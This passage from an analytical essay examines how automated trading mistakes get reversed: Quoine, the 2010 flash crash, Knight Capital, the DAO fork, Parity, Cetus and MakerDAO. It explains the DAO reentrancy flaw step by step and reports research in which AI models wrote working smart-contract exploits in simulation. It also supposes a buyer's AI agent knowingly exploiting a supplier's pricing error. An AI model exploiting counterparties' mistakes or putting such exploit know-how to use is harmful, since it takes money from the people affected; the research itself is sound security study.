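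The test also gives a firm some reason not to watch its own agents. B2C2's founders monitored trades only from 8am to 6pm, Greenwich time, and these trades happened late in the evening. If Boonen had seen the orders running out and left the program running in the hope of a windfall, the outcome might have been different. Singapore courts treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but monitoring trades only during set hours doesn't count as deliberate blindness.

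Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. He thought the answer was obvious, and Boonen's email showed that B2C2 had reached it too. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and saw no reason why people who trade through them should lose the protection they would have had in person. Quoine's carelessness did not settle the matter for him. He pointed out that the court would have faced the same question if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the Quoter Program and nobody had been at fault.

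Mance would have let the court set the trades aside, but he thought a court could have refused if B2C2's program had sold the bitcoin on to an innocent buyer. Nobody had argued that the sales on the nine other exchanges should prevent the reversal here.

Mance's result seems fairer on these facts. B2C2 had given up ether worth 12 bitcoin, and its director could tell within hours that something had broken. But Mance's test is hard for a trading program to apply. A price 250 times too high is easy to identify as an error, while one 30% too high might be an error or the result of poor trading conditions in a thin market. A program that resells within seconds has to determine immediately whether its purchase will stand, which took the courts almost three years in B2C2's case.

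### Who paid for the reversal

The trial judge refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin because the price of bitcoin had risen so much since the trades that buying replacements would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2 was entitled to compensation instead, and both courts left the amount to a later stage. The Block's *Crypto market maker B2C2 wins case against Quoine* reported after the appeal that Quoine had to pay damages.

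The size of such an award depends heavily on the date a court uses to value the bitcoin, because the price could triple between the wrongful reversal and the judgment. RPC's *Crypto damages quantification* describes a later English case in which the court also declined to order delivery of the coins and left the choice of date to a further hearing.

Quoine's cancellation had already cleared the borrowers' negative balances, so the loss fell on Quoine. Quoine might well have lost the money even if it had let the trades stand. The appeal judges compared a customer's balance to a bank deposit, meaning a debt that Quoine owed, and Pulsar had far too little bitcoin to cover that debt.

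### A threshold chosen after the market closed

American stock exchanges already had rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades when prices collapsed on 6 May 2010. Mary Schapiro chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those exchanges. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010), she told Congress that the Dow Jones index of large companies fell by about 5.5% in the five minutes to 2.47pm, then recovered nearly all of that in a minute and a half. Some individual shares fell much further, including one that opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again.

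The penny price came from a "stub quote", which worked much like B2C2's fallback price. A market maker that doesn't want to trade may offer to buy at a penny as a placeholder. Nobody expects a sale at that price, but when the serious buyers withdraw, a market order to sell is filled at the best remaining offer, which may be the penny. Some investors had also left standing instructions to sell if a share fell below a certain price, and the fall turned these into market orders. Schapiro thought human involvement would probably have prevented the absurd trades.

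In her testimony five days after the crash, Schapiro could not identify a single cause. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, later pointed to one large trade in futures on the S&P 500 share index on a day when the market was already weak, in a joint report that FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises. Between 2.40pm and 3pm, investors traded about two billion shares worth $56 billion, over 98% of them at prices within 10% of their 2.40pm level.

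As the markets closed, officials from the exchanges agreed on a common standard. They would cancel any trade made in those 20 minutes at a price at least 60% away from the share's last price at or before 2.40pm. This removed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, according to the joint report. (Schapiro's early count was 286.)

The exchanges looked only at the price, not at what anybody knew or intended, so they could decide within hours, while the Singapore courts took years. The word "erroneous" is a little misleading, because many of these orders, like the programs in the Quoine case, did exactly what their owners had instructed.

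Any such line produces harsh results for trades close to it. Suppose a share last traded at $40 before 2.40pm. An investor sells one at a low price during the sudden fall, and the buyer resells it at $39 a few minutes later. By the close, the price is back at $40.

| Investor sells at | Distance from $40 | Exchange's decision | Investor's loss | Buyer's result after reselling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
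| $30 | 25% | Stands | $10 | $9 gain |
| $17 | 57.5% | Stands | $23 | $22 gain |
| $15 | 62.5% | Cancelled | None | $1 loss |

The investor who sold at $17 loses more than half the value of the share, while the one who sold at $15 gets the share back. Cancelling the $15 purchase also turns the buyer's profit into a loss. The buyer's resale at $39 is well within the limit and stands, so the buyer has to pay $40 for another share to deliver.

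### Four million trades, and six stocks

The exchanges faced a very different request on 1 August 2012. A New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders began that day, and Knight Capital, a large American broker, had prepared new software for it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight's order router took a customer's order and sent out smaller orders to fill it. The new code reused a flag, a setting on each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it.

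Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In the last days of July 2012, a technician installed the new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it once a customer's order was filled.

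In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions.

Knight had chances to stop the trades. From about 8am, an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but staff didn't usually read messages of that kind. One internal account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. During the crisis, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which seemed like a sensible way to return to a safe state. This made the damage worse, because those servers still held Power Peg too and now began to run it.

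The New York Stock Exchange examined unusual trades in about 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to MPR News' *Firm says it has fixed cause of trading glitch* (2012). One of the six was Wizzard Software, which rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the night before. Most of the others had moved far less. The SEC identified 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight's main error was trading too much, so a rule for cancelling trades at absurd prices could do little to help it.

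Knight's mistake was as obvious as Quoine's, but most of the people who traded with Knight had bought or sold at fairly ordinary prices and had no reason to suspect a fault. They would have used the money or shares in other trades. If the exchanges had cancelled all of Knight's trades, they would have had to cancel those later trades too or leave somebody else to cover them. A general right to cancel would also invite abuse, because a firm would keep quiet about its program's profitable mistakes and report only the ones that lost money.

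Knight could still close out its positions by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold. This ended its exposure to further price changes but did not recover the money it had lost. It also did not undo the effects on other traders. The SEC found that some had got worse prices because of the flood of orders and others had got better ones.

Knight had already had a warning from a smaller loss. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The loss left Knight with plenty of money to act on the lesson, but it fixed only that system and did not check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. After the much larger loss, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) announced this as its first case under a rule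 that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. By then Knight had combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

### Why the limit should come before the trade

After the 2010 crash, Schapiro met the leaders of six exchanges, and they agreed that the standards for cancelling trades must be clear to everyone in the market. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) explains that this is partly because uncertainty about which trades will stand affects how traders trade and whether they are willing to offer to buy or sell at all.

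Suppose the $40 share falls to $20 and a trading program predicts that it will recover. If the exchange has said in advance that it will cancel only trades at least 60% away, the program can safely buy at $20 and resell at $30. If the exchange might choose any threshold after the close, the same purchase could lead to a loss. The program may then do better to stay out, which leaves panicked sellers with even fewer buyers, so the price falls further and uncertainty about cancellations can lead to more trades that need correcting.

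By August 2012 the exchanges had clearer rules for cancelling trades. In a statement that the law firm CMS quoted in *SEC* (2012), Schapiro said that "clearly defined rules" had guided the exchanges in deciding which of Knight's trades they could cancel, and that this had given the market certainty. Nearly all of Knight's mistaken trades stood. Traders on the other side could keep what they had bought without waiting for regulators to decide whether Knight deserved relief.

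Because the limit is fixed, an opportunistic trader can write a program that places offers just close enough to the last price to be safe from cancellation, then wait for somebody else's software to fail. The exchanges reduced this risk with circuit breakers, which stop trading before prices move that far. Under the first version, from June 2010, trading in an S&P 500 share paused for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. The pause gives people time to find a fault or place sensible orders, which can prevent trades that they would otherwise want to unwind.

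Quoine's contract could have included a similar rule, stating that it would cancel any trade priced more than a set distance from the average on several other exchanges. B2C2's program could then have taken the rule into account before it resold the bitcoin. Mance acknowledged that suitable conditions of business could have dealt with the problem, though he didn't think their absence should decide the case.

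### Mistakes when nobody wrote the price

The majority's test in the Quoine case depends on a programmer having chosen the price, or at least the rule that produced it. The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input and couldn't develop its own responses to new conditions. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, had expected the law to develop further for AI systems that might be said to have a mind of their own.

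A language model may have only one of these two features of a deterministic program. An operator may be able to make it repeat the same answer to the same input, but nobody wrote that answer, and nobody could have found it by reading the code. It is also unclear who counts as the programmer. The developer trained the model, another company may have built the agent around it, and the owner gave it instructions. Each of them could truthfully deny having thought about the price.

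Suppose a supplier's agent offers machine parts at $10 each when it means $1,000. A buyer's AI agent writes in its log that the price is probably a typing error and orders 500 before the supplier can correct it. A human buyer who did this would probably lose the contract, because the buyer knew of the mistake. Under the majority's test, which depends on what a person knew, the buyer's company could argue that no person knew anything until the next morning, even though the agent's log had recorded the price as a probable error.

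Part of the test would still apply. Courts could examine the instructions the owner gave the agent, much as they examined Boonen's reasons for the fallback price. An owner who told the agent to look for suppliers' pricing errors and order quickly would have a weak case. An owner who had seen the agent exploit such errors before and left it running would too, since the majority counted what a person learns while the program is in use. The test would be harder to apply if the agent exploited a mistake without anyone having asked it to.

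Mance's question is easier to apply here because it doesn't depend on how the software works or whether a language model can know anything. A court would ask whether a reasonable buyer who knew the usual price would have seen that $10 was an error. But marginal prices would still be a problem, and AI agents may also agree to unusual terms that are harder than a price to compare with the market.

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which countries can adopt in their own legislation (UN Information Service, 2024). It covers contracts made by automated systems, including AI, smart contracts and dealings between machines. While preparing it, UNCITRAL acknowledged that it may be difficult to explain what an autonomous AI system did or to trace the result to what a particular party wanted.

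The Model Law's rule for attributing actions avoids much of this difficulty. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL also specified that a party cannot escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. The supplier in the example therefore couldn't disown the $10 offer just by showing that it hadn't expected its agent to make it.

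But Article 7 leaves other rules about the legal consequences in place, and the Model Law deals with unexpected actions separately in Article 8. So even if the offer is legally the supplier's, the supplier may still be able to argue that the buyer can't enforce it. A court that applied Article 7 together with the Quoine test would know whose offer it was but would still have to identify a human whose knowledge mattered.

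Businesses can settle more of this in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard terms that companies could use when their systems make contracts with each other. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not approved. For prices, two companies could follow the stock exchanges and agree that either may cancel an order within an hour if its price is more than, say, 50% away from the average price of the last ten orders. The buyer's agent could then wait an hour before reselling the parts, and nobody would have to work out what information the model had. The companies would need a separate limit on quantity, because otherwise an agent that ordered 50,000 parts at the correct price would leave its owner in Knight's position.

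## The DAO theft of 2016 and the rewriting of Ethereum's record

No company runs Ethereum, so nobody can cancel a transaction the way Quoine or the New York Stock Exchange could cancel a trade. In June 2016 an unknown attacker used a flaw in a smart contract called The DAO to take about 3.6 million ether. Less than five weeks later, most of the network switched to new software that returned the ether to The DAO's investors. A minority refused and continued the old record as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. Both The DAO and the program that attacked it were rule-based and used no AI.

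The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was an investment fund without managers. Investors sent it ether in exchange for tokens, which let them vote on projects, and the contract automatically paid the winning projects. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) reported that the fund had raised 11.5 million ether, worth $150 million, in three weeks and controlled 16% of all ether. The paper called for a pause because the fund's rules encouraged investors to vote strategically instead of honestly.

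To leave the fund, an investor had to propose a "split", wait a week, move their share into a smaller copy called a child DAO, and then wait again before spending any of it. Sirer (2026) recalls in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* that this convoluted exit was one of the first things that worried him. The same process later gave investors a chance to recover the money.

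### How one deposit came out several times

When an Ethereum contract sends ether to another contract, it can trigger the receiving contract's code. The DAO paid a departing investor first and then reduced the investor's recorded balance, so the receiving contract could request the same money again in between. Sirer compares this to a cash machine that dispenses money before it updates the account.

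Suppose a contract holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to the attacker.

| Step | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether left in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's program asks to withdraw 10 | 10 | 100 |
| The contract pays, and the attacker's program immediately asks again | 10 | 90 |
| The contract pays again, and the program asks a third time | 10 | 80 |
| The contract pays a third time, and the program stops asking | 10 | 70 |
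| The contract finishes all three requests and sets the balance to zero | 0 | 70 |

The attacker puts in 10 ether and takes out 30, 20 of which came from other investors. Each payment passes the contract's check because the recorded balance is still 10. If the contract set the balance to zero before paying, the second request would pay out nothing.

CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions* reported that this type of flaw had been public for more than a week, and that Slock.it, the company behind The DAO's code, had released a corrected version on 12 June while assuring investors that no funds were at risk. But nobody could edit the contract that was already running, and the correction might not have helped anyway. *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016) found that the new version was still vulnerable, because the flaw came from two functions working together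 and reviewers tend to check functions one at a time.

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, announced the attack on 17 June 2016 while it was still going on. His post, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (Buterin, 2016), appeared on the blog of the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, a third of what the fund had raised, according to the SEC's 2017 report on The DAO. Ether fell from about $20 to $15 on the news, so the stolen ether was worth about $72 million at the first price and $54 million at the second. Ten days later, the research blog Hacking Distributed (2016) put the amount at $53 million.

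### The exit rule that trapped the thief

The attacker had used the split procedure, so the stolen ether went into a child DAO with the same code and waiting periods as its parent. Buterin told investors that nobody could withdraw the ether for about 27 days. Junion (2021), in *The DAO hack*, adds the two weeks that a further proposal would have needed, for a total of 41 days, until about 28 July. Some later contracts include such delays deliberately, but nobody had designed this one to catch thieves.

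The attack stopped after about six hours, for reasons nobody has established, with most of the ether still in The DAO. Anyone could now copy the method, so a group of developers who called themselves Robin Hood decided to take the remaining ether first and return it to the investors. They needed a split proposal that was about to mature. They missed the first suitable one because Alex Van de Sande, who was due to launch the attempt, lost his internet connection half an hour before the deadline.

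Four days after the theft, other attackers began to drain the fund. The Robin Hood group joined another split and used the same flaw to withdraw ether faster than the attackers, and the blockchain processed the rescue the same way it had processed the theft. Large investors donated six million tokens to help, because a bigger balance meant a bigger payment each time. SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that the group had secured 7.2 million ether, while BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"* (2017) later put the figure at about 8.1 million.

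The rescue alone would have returned about 0.70 ether for each ether invested. Even that was uncertain, because the rescued money was in child DAOs with the same flaw. According to BitMEX, the thief and the rescuers could have followed each other from one child DAO to the next indefinitely, with neither side able to spend anything.

### A freeze that anyone could have jammed

Buterin first proposed a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that older software can still accept. Miners, who then ran the computers that added blocks to Ethereum, would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, presented this as a temporary measure that would reverse nothing and give people more time to decide. Miners could vote for it through a setting in the blocks they produced.

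On 28 June, two days before the freeze was due to start, Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Sirer explained on Hacking Distributed why the freeze was dangerous. Ethereum charges a fee, called gas, for every step of computation, and the sender pays even if the transaction fails. Under the soft fork, miners would have to discard a forbidden transaction completely and earn nothing for it. But they often couldn't tell that a transaction was forbidden until they had run it. Anyone could therefore have flooded the network, at no charge, with long, useless calculations that touched The DAO at the end.

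Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, confirmed the problem the same day and advised miners to vote against the freeze. He added that there was no urgency, because nobody could retrieve the ether before 14 July. According to Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016), miners began to change their votes within hours, and the soft fork never took effect. The delay in The DAO's code had given people time to test a remedy and reject it. Knight Capital's engineers, by contrast, had 45 minutes, and they increased the losses by trying their remedy on the live system.

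### Moving the money without rewinding the chain

The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the rules that older software rejects. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) set out the Ethereum Foundation's plan and admitted that "no decision is the right one". An online poll called carbonvote, in which each ether counted as one vote, would decide whether the Foundation's software adopted the fork by default. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) reports over 85% support for the fork. Large holders had more votes, and investors in The DAO who owned other ether could vote on their own refund.

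The fork took effect on 20 July at block 1,920,000. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners took part and that the new software had moved about 12 million ether from the thief's and the rescuers' contracts into a refund contract. Anyone with 100 DAO tokens could exchange them there for one ether.

The fork didn't erase any blocks, although people often describe it as turning back the clock. The theft is still in Ethereum's record, followed by a one-off transfer that the old rules would have forbidden. Rewinding the chain to 17 June would have cancelled every payment made in the following month. The developers didn't need to do that, because the stolen ether had never left a known set of contracts and no outsider had received it. The record of who held which tokens was also public, and miners and users could change the balances if enough of them acted together.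 If the thief had been able to sell the ether on the first day, a fork would have had to take it from the buyers or create new ether for the investors.

Investors claimed their refunds quickly. CoinDesk counted 1,188 withdrawals in the first six hours, covering about 43% of the funds, and BitMEX found that investors had claimed 97.3% by November 2017. It was hard to tell who owned some of the rest. DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security* reports that in January 2026 the people looking after it announced that about 75,000 unclaimed ether, by then worth over $220 million, would support a security fund for Ethereum. According to Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026), the organisers expect to earn about $8 million a year by staking most of this ether.

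The refunds restored the fund's money more exactly than they compensated the people who lost money. They went to whoever held the tokens at the time of the claim, and the tokens had been tradable since before the theft. Suppose an investor paid 1 ether for 100 tokens and sold them in the panic for 0.6 ether. The buyer would later collect the full 1 ether, and the original investor would still be down 0.4.

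### The chain that kept the theft

Some miners kept running the old software, and exchanges soon began trading the old chain's currency, Ethereum Classic. Buterin (2016) confirmed in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on both chains. The DAO's investors could collect twice, because the rescuers later distributed the Ethereum Classic coins they had secured.

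The thief also benefited. The fork had taken back everything on the main chain, but on the old chain the waiting periods ran out, and in September 2016 the thief moved about 3.6 million Ethereum Classic coins. BitMEX valued the thief's holdings at about $60 million in November 2017, more than the $53 million estimate for the original theft, so the thief may have come out ahead in dollars despite the fork.

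The split also created a new way to lose money. Both chains accepted the same signatures, so a payment on one could be valid on the other. If a customer sent a shop 10 ether, the shop could copy the signed message to the other chain and collect 10 Ethereum Classic coins too. Buterin advised users to use a special contract to separate their two holdings. The Ethereum Classic community complained that the Foundation had deliberately left out protection against this copying, at a cost to exchanges and thousands of users.

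### Whether the fork was right

Ethereum had advertised itself as a platform for programs that run exactly as written, without interference. Opponents of the fork thought this promise had to cover bad programs too. The supporters of Ethereum Classic included the phrase "Code is law" in their code of principles. In their Declaration of Independence, they conceded that rescuing The DAO's investors "felt right" at first, but asked "who is to say what is right and wrong?" in a global community with different laws and customs. They also argued that one ether no longer equalled another if a majority could decide that somebody's ether was tainted.

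The day after the theft, someone claiming to be the attacker thanked The DAO for its "reward" in an open letter and called any fork a seizure of legitimate property. The letter's signature was invalid, so it is poor evidence of what the attacker thought.

Supporters of the fork thought people should be able to overrule code, and that leaving the thief with about 5% of all ether would endanger the network. Buterin later said of the opponents' principles, "I personally think these fundamental values, pushed to such extremes, are silly." He and Sirer celebrated the fork with a bottle of champagne.

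The best argument against the fork is probably that it made the rules less predictable. As with the American stock exchanges in May 2010, the people in charge chose a rule for cancelling transactions after they had seen who would lose. Opponents also predicted lasting damage to confidence, but that has not happened. Sirer puts the market value of Ethereum Classic at far less than 1% of Ethereum's. But Junion, writing five years after the fork, notes that Ethereum had not bailed anyone out since, so the market values reflect the response to a single exception. Users might have reacted differently if forks had become routine.

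### Parity and Cetus

The next large request came in November 2017, and Ethereum's users turned it down. Parity Technologies, an Ethereum software company, offered wallets that needed several people's signatures to release money. All wallets of one version relied on a single shared contract for their code. Parity had left that contract without an owner, and on 6 November a user took ownership of it and destroyed it, apparently by accident. By Parity's count, this left 513,774 ether, worth roughly $150 million, stuck in 587 wallets.

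On the day of The DAO theft, Buterin advised programmers to avoid contracts holding more than about $10 million. That advice did not cover cases like Parity's, in which a shared contract can put hundreds of separate wallets at risk while holding little money itself.

The Parity freeze was technically easier to reverse than The DAO theft, because the ether had not moved and a fork could have restored the missing code. A Parity developer formally proposed this in April 2018, but about 55% of the vote in a poll weighted by ether was against it, and the ether is still frozen.

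The third case happened on Sui, a newer blockchain, where an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange run by smart contracts, on 22 May 2025. The attacker moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators agreed to ignore transactions from the thief's accounts, which froze the other $162 million. A week later, in a vote weighted by stake, about 91% backed a software change that moved the frozen funds to a recovery account without the thief's signature. Cetus covered much of the remaining loss from its own reserves and a loan from the Sui Foundation.

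| | The DAO | Parity | Cetus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.6 million ether, about $53 million | 513,774 ether, about $150 million | About $223 million |
| Had the money moved on? | No | No | About $60 million had |
| Who had to agree | Miners, users and exchanges worldwide | The same groups | A little over 100 validators |
| Speed | 33 days to the fork | Users rejected a proposal after five months | Freeze the same day, vote within about a week |
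| Outcome | Restored on the main chain | Never reversed | Mostly restored, partly compensated |

Parity's users lost more dollars than the thief took from The DAO, so the dollar amount can't explain the different outcomes. The share of all ether involved probably mattered more. The DAO had held around 15%, and its failure threatened everyone who owned ether. The Parity wallets held about half a percent. Most holders had nothing to gain from a rescue, and the freeze made their own coins slightly scarcer. There was also no thief to stop and no deadline, so delaying the decision hurt only the wallets' owners.

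Sui's validators acted much faster because there were few of them and they could coordinate. Their freeze was also easier to enforce than the one Ethereum abandoned. Hacking Distributed had noted in 2016 that miners can safely refuse transactions by source address, which they can see without running the transaction. The DAO's ether, however, sat in contracts that any account could call, so miners could not block it this way. But validators who can freeze a thief's account within hours could do the same to anyone else, and Sui's users have to trust them not to.

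Acting quickly still didn't recover the $60 million that had already moved to Ethereum, because Sui's validators had no authority over Ethereum's record.

### AI agents that find the flaws

In 2016 it took a skilled programmer to turn a known type of flaw into a theft, and AI agents can now do this too. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, researchers in programmes run by Anthropic and the AI safety training organisation MATS, tested ten AI models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. In the tests, which were published in December 2025 and ran on simulated copies of blockchains, the models together produced working exploits for 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

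Because some models might have read about the older thefts during training, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Three models together succeeded on 19 of these, or about 56%, for up to $4.6 million. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 13 of the 20 it was eligible for.

Over the year, the simulated takings from the 2025 contracts roughly doubled every 1.3 months, and the success rate rose from 2% to 56%. The success rate is the steadier measure, because two contracts accounted for 92% of the value taken, and the takings depended mainly on how much money a contract happened to hold.

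Every contract in that benchmark had a flaw, so the results don't show how common flaws are. For a second test, the researchers gave two models 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known problems. Both models found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract and $3,476 overall, which leaves an average profit of $109 per exploit. That is too little to attract a human thief, but the costs were falling quickly. The number of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) needed for a successful exploit had dropped by about 70% over four generations of Claude.

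More capable models have since replaced all of these. The Axios article *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that the next Claude model had found over 500 previously unknown, severe flaws in open-source libraries, though these were general software, not smart contracts. Sirer expects AI to discover vulnerabilities faster than humans can fix them.

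When attackers find flaws faster, developers have less time to warn users or move the money before a theft. The DAO's investors had at least a week of public warnings about this type of flaw. An attacker with an AI agent can scan a new contract on the day it appears, and bots that watch the mempool may copy the first attack within seconds.

The time after a theft doesn't have to shrink in the same way. The DAO's contract would have made the thief wait 27 days however fast the attack was. Cetus had no such rule, so the outcome depended on whether the thief or the validators moved first. An AI agent that had planned its route to another blockchain in advance could probably have moved more than $60 million before the freeze. A week-long vote or a month-long fork can help only if something else has already stopped the money.

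Defenders can use the same agents, and before launch they have the advantage. A developer can scan a single contract for about $1.22, while GPT-5 had to scan so many sound contracts that finding each vulnerable one cost $1,738. After launch, the developer may be unable to change the code, and a rescuer may have to take the money before an attacker does, as Robin Hood did. Xiao and colleagues faced this problem with both of the new flaws they found. They were helping to arrange a rescue for the first when an anonymous person recovered the funds and returned them to their owners. They could find no way to contact the developer about the second, and four days later an attacker used it to take about $1,000.

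## The MakerDAO auctions of March 2020, won with bids of almost nothing

On 12 and 13 March 2020, MakerDAO's lending system lost millions of dollars even though its contracts followed their rules exactly. The system sold borrowers' ether in automated auctions, which produced a fair price only if several programs bid against each other. For hours at a time there were hardly any competing bids, and a few programs bought about $8.3 million worth of ether for almost nothing. Nobody has proved that anyone attacked the system. The bidding programs were rule-based, not AI.

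### How the loans and auctions worked

A borrower locked ether in a smart contract called a vault and received Dai, a stablecoin meant to be worth one dollar. The ether had to be worth at least 150% of the debt. If its value fell below that, anyone could trigger a liquidation, in which MakerDAO auctioned the ether in lots of 50 to recover the debt plus a 13% penalty. MakerDAO took its prices from outside feeds and applied them an hour late to give borrowers time to repay or add collateral.

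The bidders were programs called keepers, which their owners ran for profit. Each auction had two phases, as Kjäer (2021) explains in *Quantitative Analysis of MakerDAO's Liquidation System*. Keepers first offered rising amounts of Dai for the whole lot of ether. Once a bid covered the debt and penalty, they competed to accept less ether for the same Dai, and the borrower got the rest back. The auction closed after ten minutes without a better bid. Peter Johnson, a borrower who later sued, alleged in a *Class Action Complaint* (2020) that this window had been three hours until June 2019, then one hour until October 2019.

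A bid of almost nothing did no harm if another keeper outbid it, but that keeper needed enough spare Dai and had to get its bid onto the blockchain within ten minutes. After that the sale was final. MakerDAO's token holders could change the system's rules, but they could not take ether from a keeper's account. As with the frozen Parity wallets, that would have required a change to Ethereum itself.

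### What happened on 12 March

Ether fell by 43% that day, from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. People rushed to sell or to rescue their loans, and the average transaction fee rose more than sixfold. The backlog of transactions also delayed the price feeds, and at one point MakerDAO's feed gave $166 when ether was trading at around $130.

The Maker Foundation, which developed the system, thought the late prices had helped borrowers by giving them more time. Glassnode agrees that some borrowers used the delay to save their vaults. But when the feed caught up, its price dropped by more than 20% in one step. Some borrowers had hired automatic services that read the feed and would top up their vaults before they reached the limit. The price jumped past the level at which those services would have acted, so the delay hurt these borrowers, though it helped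 people who were watching the market themselves.

About 1,200 vaults went into liquidation, which started 4,447 auctions, according to the Foundation's account in MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020). Only about four keepers were active. The Foundation's own keeper had technical problems and couldn't bid for several hours. Another ran out of Dai and had to sell the ether it had won before it could bid again, but the exchanges were also congested, and Dai was so scarce that it traded as high as $1.126. The other two keepers bid almost nothing in many of the auctions.

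A keeper with enough Dai could still fail to get a bid through. Blocknative's *Evidence of Mempool Manipulation on Black Thursday* traces auction 1866. One keeper sent a zero bid just before 16:00 UTC, and it reached the blockchain 26 seconds later. At 16:08, with about two minutes left, a second keeper sent a much higher bid and offered more than twice the transaction fee, but the bid never got through. Every Ethereum account numbers its transactions, and the network processes them in order. Overloaded computers had dropped an earlier, lower-fee transaction from the second keeper, so everything it sent afterwards had to wait, whatever fee it offered. The keeper tried again at 16:15 with ten times the fee, but the bid was still blocked and the auction was already over.

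The keeper had detected the bad price and responded to it. To fix the problem, it would have had to find the missing transaction and resend it with a higher fee. Kjäer notes that many keepers never checked whether their bids had reached the blockchain.

Blocknative counted 3,994 auctions, of which 1,462 were won with bids of zero. Kjäer counted 4,094 auctions of ether over the two days and found that only 1,210 of them, or 29.6%, reached the second phase, in which bidders compete to leave the borrower some ether. Together, these counts suggest that roughly 1,400 more auctions closed above zero without reaching that phase. In the worst hour, from 3pm to 4pm on 12 March, nearly 800 auctions ended and the median price was close to zero. Prices were fairly reasonable from 5pm to 11pm, then collapsed again in the early hours of 13 March.

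### One auction in numbers

Suppose a borrower has 50 ether in a vault and owes 4,000 Dai. When ether falls to $120, the collateral is worth $6,000, exactly 150% of the debt, and any further fall allows a liquidation. MakerDAO then has to recover 4,520 Dai, including the penalty. The table ignores fees and the keeper's normal profit.

| | Competitive auction | Winning bid of almost zero |
|---|---|---|
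| Keeper | Pays 4,520 Dai for 37.67 ether, worth $4,520 | Pays almost nothing for 50 ether, worth $6,000 |
| Borrower | Gets back 12.33 ether, worth $1,480 | Gets back nothing |
| MakerDAO | Recovers the 4,000 Dai and earns a 520 Dai penalty | Recovers almost nothing |

Of the keeper's $6,000 gain, $1,480 should have gone to the borrower and $4,520 to MakerDAO. In both columns the borrower keeps the 4,000 Dai from the original loan and no longer has to repay it. So compared with a perfect auction, a zero bid cost the borrower only about a quarter of the collateral's value, even though the borrower lost all of the collateral.

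Johnson had 1,713.7 ether in a vault, worth about $208,000 at the liquidation price, and lost all of it to a single bot. By the same arithmetic, a perfect auction would have returned about 423 ether, worth $51,000. Across all the zero-bid auctions, the borrowers' share of the $8.3 million would be about $2.1 million. A MakerDAO community member quoted in The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) gave a similar estimate, that borrowers had received up to $2.5 million too little from all the auctions together.

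### Whether somebody caused the congestion

Blocknative, which sells tools for monitoring pending transactions, calls the liquidations "an engineered event". Its evidence is that from exactly 09:00 UTC on 12 March, more than 20 accounts kept resubmitting slightly altered transactions with fees far too low for them to go through. One account sent 418 versions of the same transaction in under an hour. Ethereum's software normally accepts a replacement only if it offers a fee at least 10% higher, but the overloaded computers running it had already dropped the earlier versions, so they treated each new one as a fresh transaction.

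This flood could have hurt the keepers in two ways. It took up space in the mempool, so the computers dropped more genuine transactions. It also lowered the estimates of programs that calculate the going fee from waiting transactions, so a keeper that relied on such an estimate would offer too little and its transaction would get stuck.

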